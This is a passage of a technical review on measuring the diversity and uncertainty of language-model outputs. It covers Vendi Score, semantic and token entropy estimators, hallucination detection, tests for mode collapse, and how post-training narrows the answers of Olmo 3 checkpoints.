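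Changing the embedding model can affect the Vendi Score more than changing the texts. Some embedding models give even unrelated texts a fairly high similarity. If every pair among 100 texts has a similarity of 0.8, the Vendi Score is 4.1. If a second model gives the same pairs a similarity of 0.4, the score is 30. Su and colleagues compared about 800 human essays with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With embeddings of meaning, the Vendi Score was 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the models' essays, a difference of 6%. With embeddings of writing style, the scores were 3.3 and 1.57, a difference of more than half. The two embeddings measure different things, so anyone monitoring diversity has to name the embedding model and keep the same version throughout.

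| Measure | What makes two texts similar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | shared n-grams | falls with length, rises with gibberish |
| Self-BLEU | shared n-grams | misses paraphrases, slow on large collections |
| Compression ratio | shared strings close together | changes with length and document order |
| Mean pairwise distance | nearby embeddings | barely moves once there are many groups |
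| Chamfer distance | nearby embeddings | inflated by isolated texts |
| Entropy of clusters | membership of the same cluster | depends on how the analyst draws the clusters |
| Vendi Score | nearby embeddings, by degree | depends heavily on the kernel |

### Axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, propose three properties that every diversity measure should have when the number of items is fixed:

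- Monotonicity: increasing any distance between items, with no other distance reduced, increases diversity.
- Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with an item not yet in the collection increases diversity.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the distances never makes diversity jump.

None of the 14 existing measures examined has all three properties. Mean pairwise distance, for example, fails uniqueness. For 16 points in a unit square, it is highest, at 0.91, when four points are stacked at each corner, while an even spread scores only 0.71. Selecting training texts to maximise this measure could therefore yield copies of a few extreme texts.

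Leinster and Cobbold's measure and the order-2 Vendi Score also fail only uniqueness. The standard Vendi Score fails monotonicity as well. In the paper's example, three items lie on a circle, and moving the third further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The first and third items already point in partly opposite directions. Reversing an item's direction doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the move concentrates the items along one line.

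Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but computing them is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast enough for large collections. They leave open whether any measure can satisfy all three axioms and be practical to compute.

Violating the uniqueness axiom may be an advantage in a measure used for monitoring. The paper proves that, under any measure that satisfies uniqueness and continuity, the score does not depend on which items have the duplicates. A chatbot that answered "apple" 97 times and "fig", "mango" and "plum" once each would score the same as one that gave each fruit 25 times. Such a measure describes the range of items a collection covers, which is how Mironov and Prokhorenkova understand diversity, but it could not detect a model concentrating on one answer. A continuous measure that could detect this must violate uniqueness.

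### Cost and sample size

Computing the Vendi Score from the full matrix takes time proportional to n³, so ten times as many texts take a thousand times as long. Researchers rarely go beyond about 20,000 items. Friedman and Dieng give a shortcut for cosine similarity. If each embedding has d numbers, a d × d matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the n × n one, and using it takes time on the order of d²n. For a million texts and embeddings of 768 numbers, that is about 1.7 million times less work. The result is exact, but there are at most 768 non-zero eigenvalues, so no corpus can score above 768.

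A Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls quickly with distance between embeddings, has no such ceiling but needs far more samples. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, computed the score for growing samples of images, text and video. With cosine similarity, the score for a standard image collection had almost stopped changing by 5,000 samples. With a Gaussian kernel, it was still rising substantially at 20,000, so two scores from different sample sizes would not be comparable.

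One solution is a truncated score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and spreads the sum of the discarded ones equally among them so that they still add up to 1. The number of samples needed is then proportional to t. With t = 10,000, the truncated score settled shortly after 10,000 samples.

Two existing approximations, the Nyström method and FKEA, estimate this truncated score rather than the original one. The Nyström method uses t randomly chosen rows of the matrix. FKEA replaces each embedding with t random features, which are waves of random frequency evaluated at that embedding. Products of these features approximate the Gaussian similarity, so the matrix can again be small, and the computing time grows only in proportion to n.

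The theoretical guarantees are much weaker than the experimental results. With cosine similarity, 768 dimensions and 20,000 samples, Ospanov and Farnia's bound allows an error of about 12.5 nats in the logarithm of the standard score at 95% confidence. The logarithm can't exceed 6.6 nats, so the bound is uninformative here. The guarantee for the order-2 score holds for every kernel, but with 20,000 samples and a true score of 25, it allows estimates anywhere from 13 to 66.

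The Vendi Score can also be too low when the sample is small. With a kernel that only gives 0 or 1, it equals the effective number from the plug-in estimate, so it has the same downward bias. Ospanov and Farnia's order-2 guarantee requires at least 26 samples at 95% confidence, more than many studies draw for each prompt.

### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020) ran an early test of diversity measures in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked crowd workers to write five different responses to a prompt, then to choose one and rephrase it five times. For each of three tasks, this produced 100 sets that varied in content and 100 that varied only in wording. They then checked how accurately each measure classified the two kinds of set using the best possible threshold, where guessing would be right half the time.

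| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

In a second test, Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead. Distinct-n tracked the temperature more closely than human ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.69 to 0.81. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording of answers, not their content. The models were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones. The lesson for choosing a measure still applies, because distinct-n would have looked best if they had run only the temperature test.

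Human ratings of diversity are also imperfect, because writing quality can influence them. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but poorly written, so they had to ask raters to judge quality first and then ignore it when rating diversity.

Shaib and colleagues measured whether existing scores agree with each other on news summaries by six models, but did not collect human ratings. They recommend reporting text length along with four scores that overlap little: the compression ratio, its part-of-speech version, self-BLEU and a count of long repeated phrases. Agreement between scores shows which ones are redundant, but scores that agree can still all miss what readers notice.

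Zhang and colleagues compared 12 diversity measures with GPT-4o's judgements of which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. On sets from GPT-4-turbo, the Vendi Score of order 0.5 with embeddings agreed with the judge in 80.7% of pairs, and self-BLEU agreed in 48.4%, about the rate expected from guessing. Nearly all of that gap came from sets of nonsensical or shuffled sentences, where self-BLEU agreed only 27.6% of the time. On well-formed sentences, the Vendi Score agreed in 80.2% of pairs and self-BLEU in 73.5%. On a second dataset, where models explained why a statement makes no sense, both measures agreed with the judge about 77% of the time.

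The evidence for the advantage on bad sentences is weak. Five trained annotators checked the judge on 70 pairs and agreed with it 80.6% of the time, but all the pairs came from the well-formed sets. The prompt also included an instruction for GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

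Two papers from 2026 show that measures of diversity still disagree. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares methods of training models to write varied stories. Its own method was 31.25% more diverse than a rival, DDPO, by human ratings, but only 10.50% more diverse by its automatic measure. The paper suggests that raters gave DDPO lower diversity ratings because its stories were worse. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), scores from a language model acting as judge, from embeddings and from n-grams had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.67 with each other across 60 experimental conditions. The paper concludes that its comparisons of methods hold whichever family of measures is used. This seems too strong, since its figures for the ranking of methods imply that two families disagree on nearly one pair of methods in five. Agreement was even weaker on single sets of ten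 responses, the level at which a monitor would look for trouble.

### Diversity of whole datasets

Many of these measures also apply to training data, but most were designed for small sets of answers. Lee, Miranda and Koyejo proposed the diversity coefficient for large corpora in 2023. It is the average distance between random batches of text, where each batch is represented by how the parameters of a fixed probe model respond to it. Comparing batches avoids comparing every pair of documents. The batch size has to stay fixed, because large random batches from a well-mixed corpus all resemble each other, however varied the documents are.

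Length again changes the ranking for instruction data, the example requests and answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Shaib and colleagues measured five such datasets. By compression ratio, where lower means more varied, Dolly ranked first at 2.58 and Open Assistant third at 2.89. After they controlled for length, Open Assistant ranked first at 2.37 and Dolly third at 2.83. They left out self-BLEU because they estimated that pairwise scores like it would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

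Su and colleagues tested their tool on mixtures with a known order of diversity. They took 1,000 lines of news and replaced part of the sample with scientific abstracts, software discussions and video transcripts, keeping the total at 1,000 lines. The Vendi Score rose from 90 to 138, 179 and 203. Graph Entropy, another default measure in the tool, converts each text's distances to all the others into shares and adds up the entropies of those shares. It rose from 6,898.4 to 6,902.2, with a small dip on the way. The maximum for 1,000 texts is about 6,907, so even the news sample was close to it. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) warns that Graph Entropy also grows with the number of texts, so it can't be used to compare datasets of different sizes.

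Researchers often skip such checks. In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 135 image and text datasets. They argue that curators should treat diversity as social scientists treat abstract concepts such as intelligence. Curators would first define the property they mean by "diversity", then choose a measure, and then test whether the measure captures that property. The definition matters because curators use the word for very different things. According to *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found five meanings, including the content of the data, the demographics within it and the backgrounds of the annotators.

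Researchers also use some kinds of diversity measure much more than others. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and Melnik, 2025) reviewed more than 300 papers. The two most common families of measures were counts of distinct items and average distances, and almost no measures covered only balance, meaning how evenly items are spread over categories. If one website's share of a corpus grows from 5% to 50% and no category disappears, the corpus loses balance but a count of categories stays the same. In *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) also ask researchers to evaluate their measures and caution against blindly optimising them, since a dataset's quality depends on more than diversity.

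One way to validate a diversity measure is to test it on data whose diversity is known. Su and colleagues built four audio collections of the same 327 sentences, read by two, three, four or five speakers. Using embeddings of the speakers' voices, the Vendi Score was 12.6, 20.7, 24.8 and 26.5 respectively. The score ranked the collections correctly but was far above the number of speakers, because recordings of one person are not identical. The fifth speaker raised the score by only 7%, so an alarm triggered by a 10% fall would have missed the loss of one of the five speakers.

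## The entropy of a model's answers

An operator who can read a language model's next-token probabilities doesn't have to estimate them by counting, which avoids much of the difficulty with small samples. But a model's answers have several entropies, and one can rise while another falls. Entropies below are in nats.

### Tokens, whole answers and meanings

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, averaged over the tokens of an answer. Whole-answer entropy treats each distinct text as a separate outcome, even when two answers differ only by a comma. Semantic entropy groups all answers with the same meaning into one outcome.

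The chain rule links token entropy to whole-answer entropy. It applies the adding-up property of Shannon entropy one token at a time:

H(whole answer) = H(token 1) + H(token 2 | token 1) + H(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Each term is the average uncertainty at that step, given the text so far. When all answers have the same length, token entropy is this sum divided by the length. The same property also separates meaning from wording:

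H(whole answer) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

Suppose a user asks two chatbots for the capital of Australia, and each answers in two tokens, an opening word and a city. The rephrasing chatbot picks one of four opening words with equal probability and then always names Canberra. The guessing chatbot always opens with the same word and then picks Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth with equal probability. Both have a whole-answer entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and a token entropy of half that, 0.69 nats. But semantic entropy is zero for the rephrasing chatbot, which varies only its wording, and 1.39 nats for the guessing chatbot.

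Token entropy also depends on the length of the answer. If the guessing chatbot adds 98 tokens of fixed explanation, its token entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.014, although it guesses as much as before.

Reinforcement learning can push token entropy and answer entropy in opposite directions. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. They sampled 32 responses to each question in five mathematics benchmarks and measured both token entropy and the entropy of the final answers. In mathematics, the final answer can serve as a proxy for a response's meaning, because two derivations that end in the same number give the same answer.

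| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Final-answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Token choices became more uncertain, while final answers became more concentrated and more often correct. Small-sample bias probably does not explain the fall in final-answer entropy. The plug-in estimate usually underestimates entropy more for the more varied model, so the true fall is probably larger.

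Other models, including Skywork and two versions of AceReason, lost entropy in both their tokens and their final answers. Even among these models, token entropy was a poor predictor of the variety of final answers. Skywork had lower token entropy than the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model (0.16 compared with 0.23) but higher final-answer entropy (0.54 compared with 0.50), and the order was the same on all five benchmarks. Part of the mismatch may come from phrases that only structure the reasoning. Token entropy mixes this "scaffolding" with content, so *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates the two within each next-token distribution.

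### Estimating entropy with and without probabilities

The simplest way to estimate whole-answer entropy is to sample several answers, compute the surprise of each from its token probabilities, and average the results. This estimate is unbiased for any number of samples. For the chatbot with 100 equally likely answers, every answer has a surprise of 4.61 nats, so a single sample gives the correct entropy. An estimate based on counting how often each answer appears among ten samples could not exceed 2.30 nats.

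The estimate is noisy when some answers are more surprising than others. If the fruit-naming chatbot's true probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, each "apple" contributes 0.36 nats and any other fruit contributes 2.30. The average over ten answers then has a standard error of 0.28 nats, which is large compared with the true entropy of 0.94.

A Rao-Blackwellised estimator removes part of this noise by using the whole distribution at each step:

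1. Sample a few answers.
2. At every step of each answer, compute the entropy of the full next-token distribution. This replaces the surprise of the one token that the sampler drew.
3. Add up these entropies over the steps of each answer.
4. Average the totals over the answers.

If each fruit is a single token, this gives exactly 0.94 nats from one answer. For longer answers, some noise remains because the distributions at later steps depend on the tokens sampled earlier. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the method to estimate the entropy of the next several tokens and reports very low variance with two to four samples.

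*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses the same technique to compare two models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is how much more surprising one model's text is, on average, under the other model's probabilities than under its own. A monitor with access to both a model and its baseline could use the divergence to measure how far the model has moved from that baseline, even when its entropy stays the same.

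Many interfaces reveal only the most likely tokens at each step. Commercial interfaces show at most 20, according to *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026). Leaving out the other tokens makes the calculated entropy too low. With 100 equally likely tokens, for example, the top 20 contribute only 0.92 of the 4.61 nats. In the paper's tests, however, using the full vocabulary made little difference, probably because the top 20 tokens usually held nearly all the probability.

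These estimators don't work with an interface that returns only text. An operator can still sample repeatedly and count final answers or meanings, but the resulting entropy estimate is biased downward, like any other plug-in estimate. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes another method, which builds a table of word frequencies from the sampled answers and uses it in place of the model's probabilities. It pools words with very similar embeddings and scores an answer as suspicious if its words are rare in the table. The table ignores word order, so "Brazil beat Germany" and "Germany beat Brazil" get the same score.

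### Semantic entropy, step by step

Measuring semantic entropy requires grouping answers by meaning. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Compare the answers in pairs, using a language model or a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Give each group the total probability of its answers, rescale so that the groups add up to 1, and compute the entropy. If the interface returns only text, use each group's share of the sample instead.

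*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Suppose six of ten answers name G12C and four name G12D, each worded differently. The entropy of the strings is 2.30 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, the entropy of a 60–40 split.

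The grouping rule can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service launched, and some answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the rule put them in separate groups. Semantic entropy was high even though the answers did not conflict.

In *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The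 version of semantic entropy that needs only the model's text performed about as well as the full version.

Long answers need extra steps because they contain many claims. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split each text into claims and write questions that each claim answers. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question. They scored each claim by computing the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, then averaging over the questions.

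### Working with ten samples or fewer

Ten samples often miss some of a model's possible meanings. If the frequencies of meanings are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then ten answers will on average miss at least one meaning once there are more than four. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the plug-in version of semantic entropy is too low at typical sample sizes. They estimate the number of meanings from the Good-Turing coverage as

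k × n / (n − f₁)

where k is the number of meanings in the sample, n the number of answers, and f₁ the number of meanings that appear once. If the ten fruit answers were ten sampled meanings, this would give 4 × 10/7, or 5.7. The formula treats the share of meanings seen as equal to the share of probability seen, which is right only if all meanings are equally likely. When the unseen meanings are rarer than the others, there are more of them than the formula suggests.

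The formula, like the Chao-Shen estimator, is undefined when every answer has a different meaning. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use a second estimate, computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix of pairwise entailment probabilities. Otherwise, they use the larger of the two estimates. They then use the result to set the coverage in the Chao-Shen formula.

On biomedical questions, this reduced the typical error at ten samples to 0.8–0.9 nats, from 1.3–1.4 for the plug-in estimator and 1.0–1.1 for ordinary Chao-Shen. These errors were measured against a reference value that was itself estimated, from 100 samples with token probabilities. But an error detector only has to rank questions correctly, and the estimated number of meanings alone did that as well as many scores that are more complex.

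*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to estimate the mean and variance of the semantic entropy. It also places a prior on the number of meanings. A monitor could use the variance to draw more answers only for the questions where the estimate is still uncertain.

Once trained, single-pass probes avoid repeated sampling. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) describes several, including one by Kossen and co-workers that predicts semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing each token. Such a probe needs access to the model's internals and has the same weaknesses as the score it learns to predict. Schuster and co-workers, who trained a similar predictor, point out that their training target is zero whenever a model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

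### When all the answers fall into one group

How often a model repeats one answer therefore affects every method of this kind. Liu drew ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, from the post-trained model Qwen3-14B. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.5. Token entropy, computed from a single answer, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions.

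The value of 0.5 follows from arithmetic, because any detector has an AUROC of 0.5 on cases that it can't distinguish. Semantic entropy can still help detect errors across the full set of questions. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions consistently and gets 10 of them wrong, and answers the other 60 inconsistently and gets 30 wrong. Flagging the inconsistent answers gives an overall AUROC of 0.625, even though the score can't separate right from wrong among the consistent ones. Its performance on the full benchmark matters more, as does how that performance depends on the grouping method.

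| Method | Questions | Share with one group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, grouping by shared characters | 790 | 40% | 0.548 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping by embeddings | 790 | 79% | 0.542 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping by mutual entailment | 200 | 6–9% | 0.50–0.51 |
| Token entropy | 790 | does not apply | 0.599 |

The figure of 40% of questions with a single group of answers comes from grouping answers by shared characters. This method merges two answers if at least 40% of the two-character sequences found in either one occur in both. It would group "the seeds are poisonous" with "the seeds are not poisonous", so the model may have contradicted itself on some of the questions counted as having a single group. The share of such questions also depends on the threshold, but the paper reports this effect inconsistently. The main text says the share rises as the threshold gets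 stricter, but a stricter threshold can only split groups, so the share should fall, as an appendix reports.

With mutual entailment, the grouping method that defines semantic entropy, all the answers fell into a single group for only 6–9% of questions, yet the AUROC was close to chance. Uniform answers, to which Liu attributes the poor results, were too rare to explain them. The entailment models may have split paraphrases into separate groups, or the answering model may have been as consistent when wrong as when right. The sample was also small, with a confidence interval for the AUROC of about 0.42 to 0.59 for the largest entailment model.

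Short answers also inflated the share of single groups. Liu capped answers at 40 tokens in the main experiment, and raising the cap to 200 tokens on 50 questions reduced the share from 32% to 8%. In a separate test with 200-token answers from Mistral-7B, semantic entropy with mutual entailment reached an AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.599 for token entropy in the main experiment, though the two experiments used different models.

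Liu also compared Qwen3-14B with its base model on 200 questions. The base model gave a single group on 1.0% of them and the post-trained model on 28.5%. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6. This is strong evidence that post-training made this model's answers more uniform, at least in wording. Other post-trained models had much lower rates:

| Post-trained model | Share with one group |
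|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 28.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.5% |

The paper explains the success of token entropy by arguing that preference optimisation removes variety between answers but leaves much of the uncertainty about individual tokens. Its data for Zephyr suggest the opposite, since token entropy fell by 34% from the base model to the final one, while semantic entropy fell by only 13%. The true fall in semantic entropy may have been larger, because ten samples can't show more than 2.30 nats and the base model was already at 2.17, but these figures still don't show that token entropy falls less.

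Token entropy was not a strong detector either. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.52 for it on TruthfulQA. On school mathematics problems it reached 0.724, but response length alone reached 0.849, and adding entropy to length improved the result by only 0.002.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters compressed to 4-bit precision. Its advice is still sensible. An operator should measure how often all of the model's answers fall into one group before relying on semantic entropy.

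### Estimating accuracy for a whole subject area

Entropy may be more useful for estimating the average accuracy of many answers than for judging single ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro summarise the token entropies of each answer in up to 17 statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and the spread. They use a small classifier to turn these statistics into a probability that the answer is correct, then average the probabilities over a subject area to estimate the model's accuracy there.

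A classifier can estimate a model's accuracy well even when it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model answers 60% of chemistry questions correctly and the classifier gives every answer a probability of 0.6, its AUROC is 0.5 but its accuracy estimate is exact. In the experiments, the error in the accuracy estimates was almost unrelated to the AUROC for single answers.

The experiments used nine models and ten science and mathematics benchmarks. After training on one easy and one very hard benchmark, the classifier estimated accuracy on the other eight with average errors of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. After training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty, the errors were 9 to 19 points. A simpler method did better across all the training sets. It uses labelled answers to choose a threshold for a single statistic, then counts how many new answers fall on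 the side that predicts a correct answer. With maximum token entropy as the statistic, its median error was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier.

The approach was less reliable for open-ended conversation, where a language model acting as judge scored the quality of answers in 11 categories. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained on ten categories at a time and predicted the score of the remaining one. For four of the nine models, the correlations between the predicted scores and the judge's scores were 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, they ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and their confidence intervals all included zero. Ministral-3 3B had a correlation of 0.98 in the science and mathematics test but −0.22 in open-ended conversation.

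An operator would therefore have to validate the method on each model and type of traffic. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also recommend retraining the classifier whenever the temperature, prompt format or other settings change, because these changes can shift entropy without affecting the model's capability.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

High semantic entropy is evidence that an answer depends partly on chance. If a factual question has one correct answer and a model gives several incompatible ones, at most one of them can be right. Low entropy shows only that the model is consistent, and its answers may still be wrong.

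Suppose one chatbot names Canberra as the capital of Australia 99% of the time and Sydney 1% of the time, and another does the reverse. Both have a semantic entropy of 0.056 nats, because entropy depends on the probabilities and not on which answer is true. Drawing more samples or using a better estimator only brings the estimate closer to 0.056. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't include errors learned from false training data among those their method is meant to detect. The method would also miss a wrong answer that someone had deliberately trained into a model.

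Training can also make errors more consistent. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares two small models before and after reinforcement learning, using 256 responses to each mathematics question. The entropy of the final answers fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the trained models often repeated the same wrong answer. A monitor that treated lower entropy as a sign of reliability would have rated these wrong answers as more reliable after training.

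Token entropy can catch some repeated falsehoods if the model is less certain about individual tokens when it is wrong. But in half of the 24 TruthfulQA categories, Liu found that wrong answers tended to have lower token entropy than correct ones. The AUROC was 0.395, although the confidence interval just reached 0.5. Comparing the answers with reference answers raised the AUROC in those categories to 0.678. The references were the benchmark's own correct answers, so a deployed monitor would need an independent source of facts to make the same comparison.

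## Detecting mode collapse

Mode collapse is when a model concentrates on far fewer answers than a stated reference does. The reference can be the base model, people who answered the same question, or a known target such as the 50 US states. Repeated answers are a problem only if the answers should vary, so ten identical answers to "name a fruit" suggest mode collapse, while ten answers of "Canberra" to "what is the capital of Australia?" do not.

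*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) quantifies this comparison with a collision ratio. This is the chance that two independent answers from the model to the same prompt match, divided by the same chance for the reference. The ratio is 1 when the model is as varied as the reference, above 1 when the model has collapsed, and below 1 when it is too varied. For the fruit-naming chatbot, the chance of a match is 0.52. If people picked equally among ten fruits, their chance would be 0.1 and the ratio would be 5.2.

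Like entropy, the ratio doesn't depend on which answers the model gives. Changing the reference can change the ratio, because a post-trained model's answers can be as varied as its base model's but less varied than people's.

### Narrowing that is not collapse

A low temperature makes any model repeat itself, so the model and the reference need the same sampling settings. An operator should also check that the settings take effect. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested a temperature of zero from 105 models through a commercial service, and 47 of them gave answers about as varied as before. Default reasoning settings matter too. Of the 25 models whose reasoning users can switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning than without it.

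Agreement on a correct answer isn't collapse either. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, therefore measure both validity and diversity. Validity is the total probability of the acceptable answers. Diversity is the effective number of answers among the acceptable ones, divided by the number of acceptable answers. If a model asked for a random US state names Texas half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 49 states, its validity is 1, its effective number of answers is 14, and its diversity is 14/50, or 0.28. When a question has only one acceptable answer, diversity is always 1, so by this measure a model can't collapse on it.

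Training is also meant to narrow a model's answers. If a base model solves a problem in 8 of 16 attempts and reinforcement learning raises that to 15, variety falls because most of the wrong answers are gone. A monitor needs to check whether the correct answers have also become more alike, for example because the model now uses one solution method instead of three.

### Tests for collapse

In the birthday test, which Arora and Zhang proposed in 2017 for image generators, the tester draws a small batch of outputs and looks for duplicates. The test is named for the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. A batch of 16 makes 120 pairs, so a source with 100 equally likely modes, or distinct kinds of answer, gives 120/100 = 1.2 matches on average. The batch size needed to find a match grows only with the square root of the number of modes,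 so with 10,000 modes, about 150 samples are enough to give one match on average.

A single batch is weak evidence. With 100 modes, a batch of 16 contains at least one match 72% of the time, and with 50 modes it does so 93% of the time. Over 20 such prompts, the expected numbers of matches are 24 and 48, with random variation of about 5 and 7, so the difference is usually clear. This is the equal-pairs estimator from earlier, and it is just as insensitive to rare answers here. A source that gives one answer 10% of the time and never repeats any other averages 1.2 matches per batch, the same as a source with 100 modes, however many other answers it has.

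Another approach is to count distinct answers. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Diddee and co-workers, sorts a model's answers to each prompt into groups that differ meaningfully, then counts the groups. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has an example based on 100 answers to the prompt "Name a shade of blue". A model trained for variety gave 40 distinct answers, and the model it started from gave about 18. Such counts rise with the number of samples, so comparisons require equal sample sizes. A count alone also doesn't show whether the extra answers are real shades of blue.

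If the acceptable answers are known, the tester can measure coverage, the share of them that appear in the sample. Even a perfect source can miss some answers. In 100 random draws from the 50 states, about 43 states appear on average, so a model that names 43 in 100 responses has done as well as random draws would on average. The tester should compare the model's coverage with what the reference would achieve from the same number of draws.

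The most exact test uses a task for which the correct output distribution is fully known. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for sequences of random digits, where every sequence should be equally likely. There are only 1,000 three-digit sequences, so they could compute the probability of each one from the model's next-token probabilities, with no sampling error. However, few practical tasks have a known target distribution, and a model that is bad at random digits may still write varied stories.

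### More prompts or more samples

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more prompts and more answers per prompt. Let c be the average chance that two answers to the same prompt match, and s the standard deviation of that chance between prompts. With n answers per prompt, the share of matching pairs has a sampling variance of about 2c(1 − c)/(n(n − 1)) for each prompt, if the answers are roughly equally likely. Adding s² and dividing by the number of prompts gives the variance of the overall average. For a fixed total number of answers, the variance is smallest at about

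n = 1 + √(2c(1 − c)) / s

If c is 0.01 and s is 0.02, the best choice is eight answers per prompt. The formula's result is slightly too high when some answers are much more common than others.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Typical error in the average chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.0009 |
| 16 | 500 | 0.0010 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.0020 |

The error barely changes between 8 and 16 answers, so the exact choice isn't critical. The best number of answers per prompt is higher when the tester compares two models on the same prompts, because differences between prompts largely cancel and s becomes the standard deviation of the change, which is usually smaller. Finding out which prompts have collapsed also requires more answers for each one.

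### One base model, three training routes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows a single base model through three kinds of post-training. It uses 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers also published its training data. The three routes are:

- Think, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning, written by two other models. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning follow.
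- Instruct, which continues from the fine-tuned Think model with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants with different rewards or training lengths.

Each checkpoint generated 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks with 164 to 817 prompts each. The tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The researchers removed the reasoning text before measuring, so the results cover only the final answers. The table shows the change in the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, as a percentage of the base model's value.

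| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came in the first stage, while Instruct also lost a large amount in the second. The paper attributes the difference to the training data, since two similar teachers supply a narrow set of examples. That is plausible, but Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity during its own fine-tuning, so the order of training may matter as well as the data.

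RL-Zero's average of 93% combines widely varying results. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six variants kept only about half of the base model's diversity, while on a code-reasoning task one variant doubled it. RL-Zero models were also much less capable than Think. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while Think solved 93%.

The average Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 after full post-training, out of a maximum of 16. On GSM8K it fell to 1.3, so the 16 answers were hardly more varied than a single answer. The score doesn't independently confirm the first measure, because both use the same embeddings.

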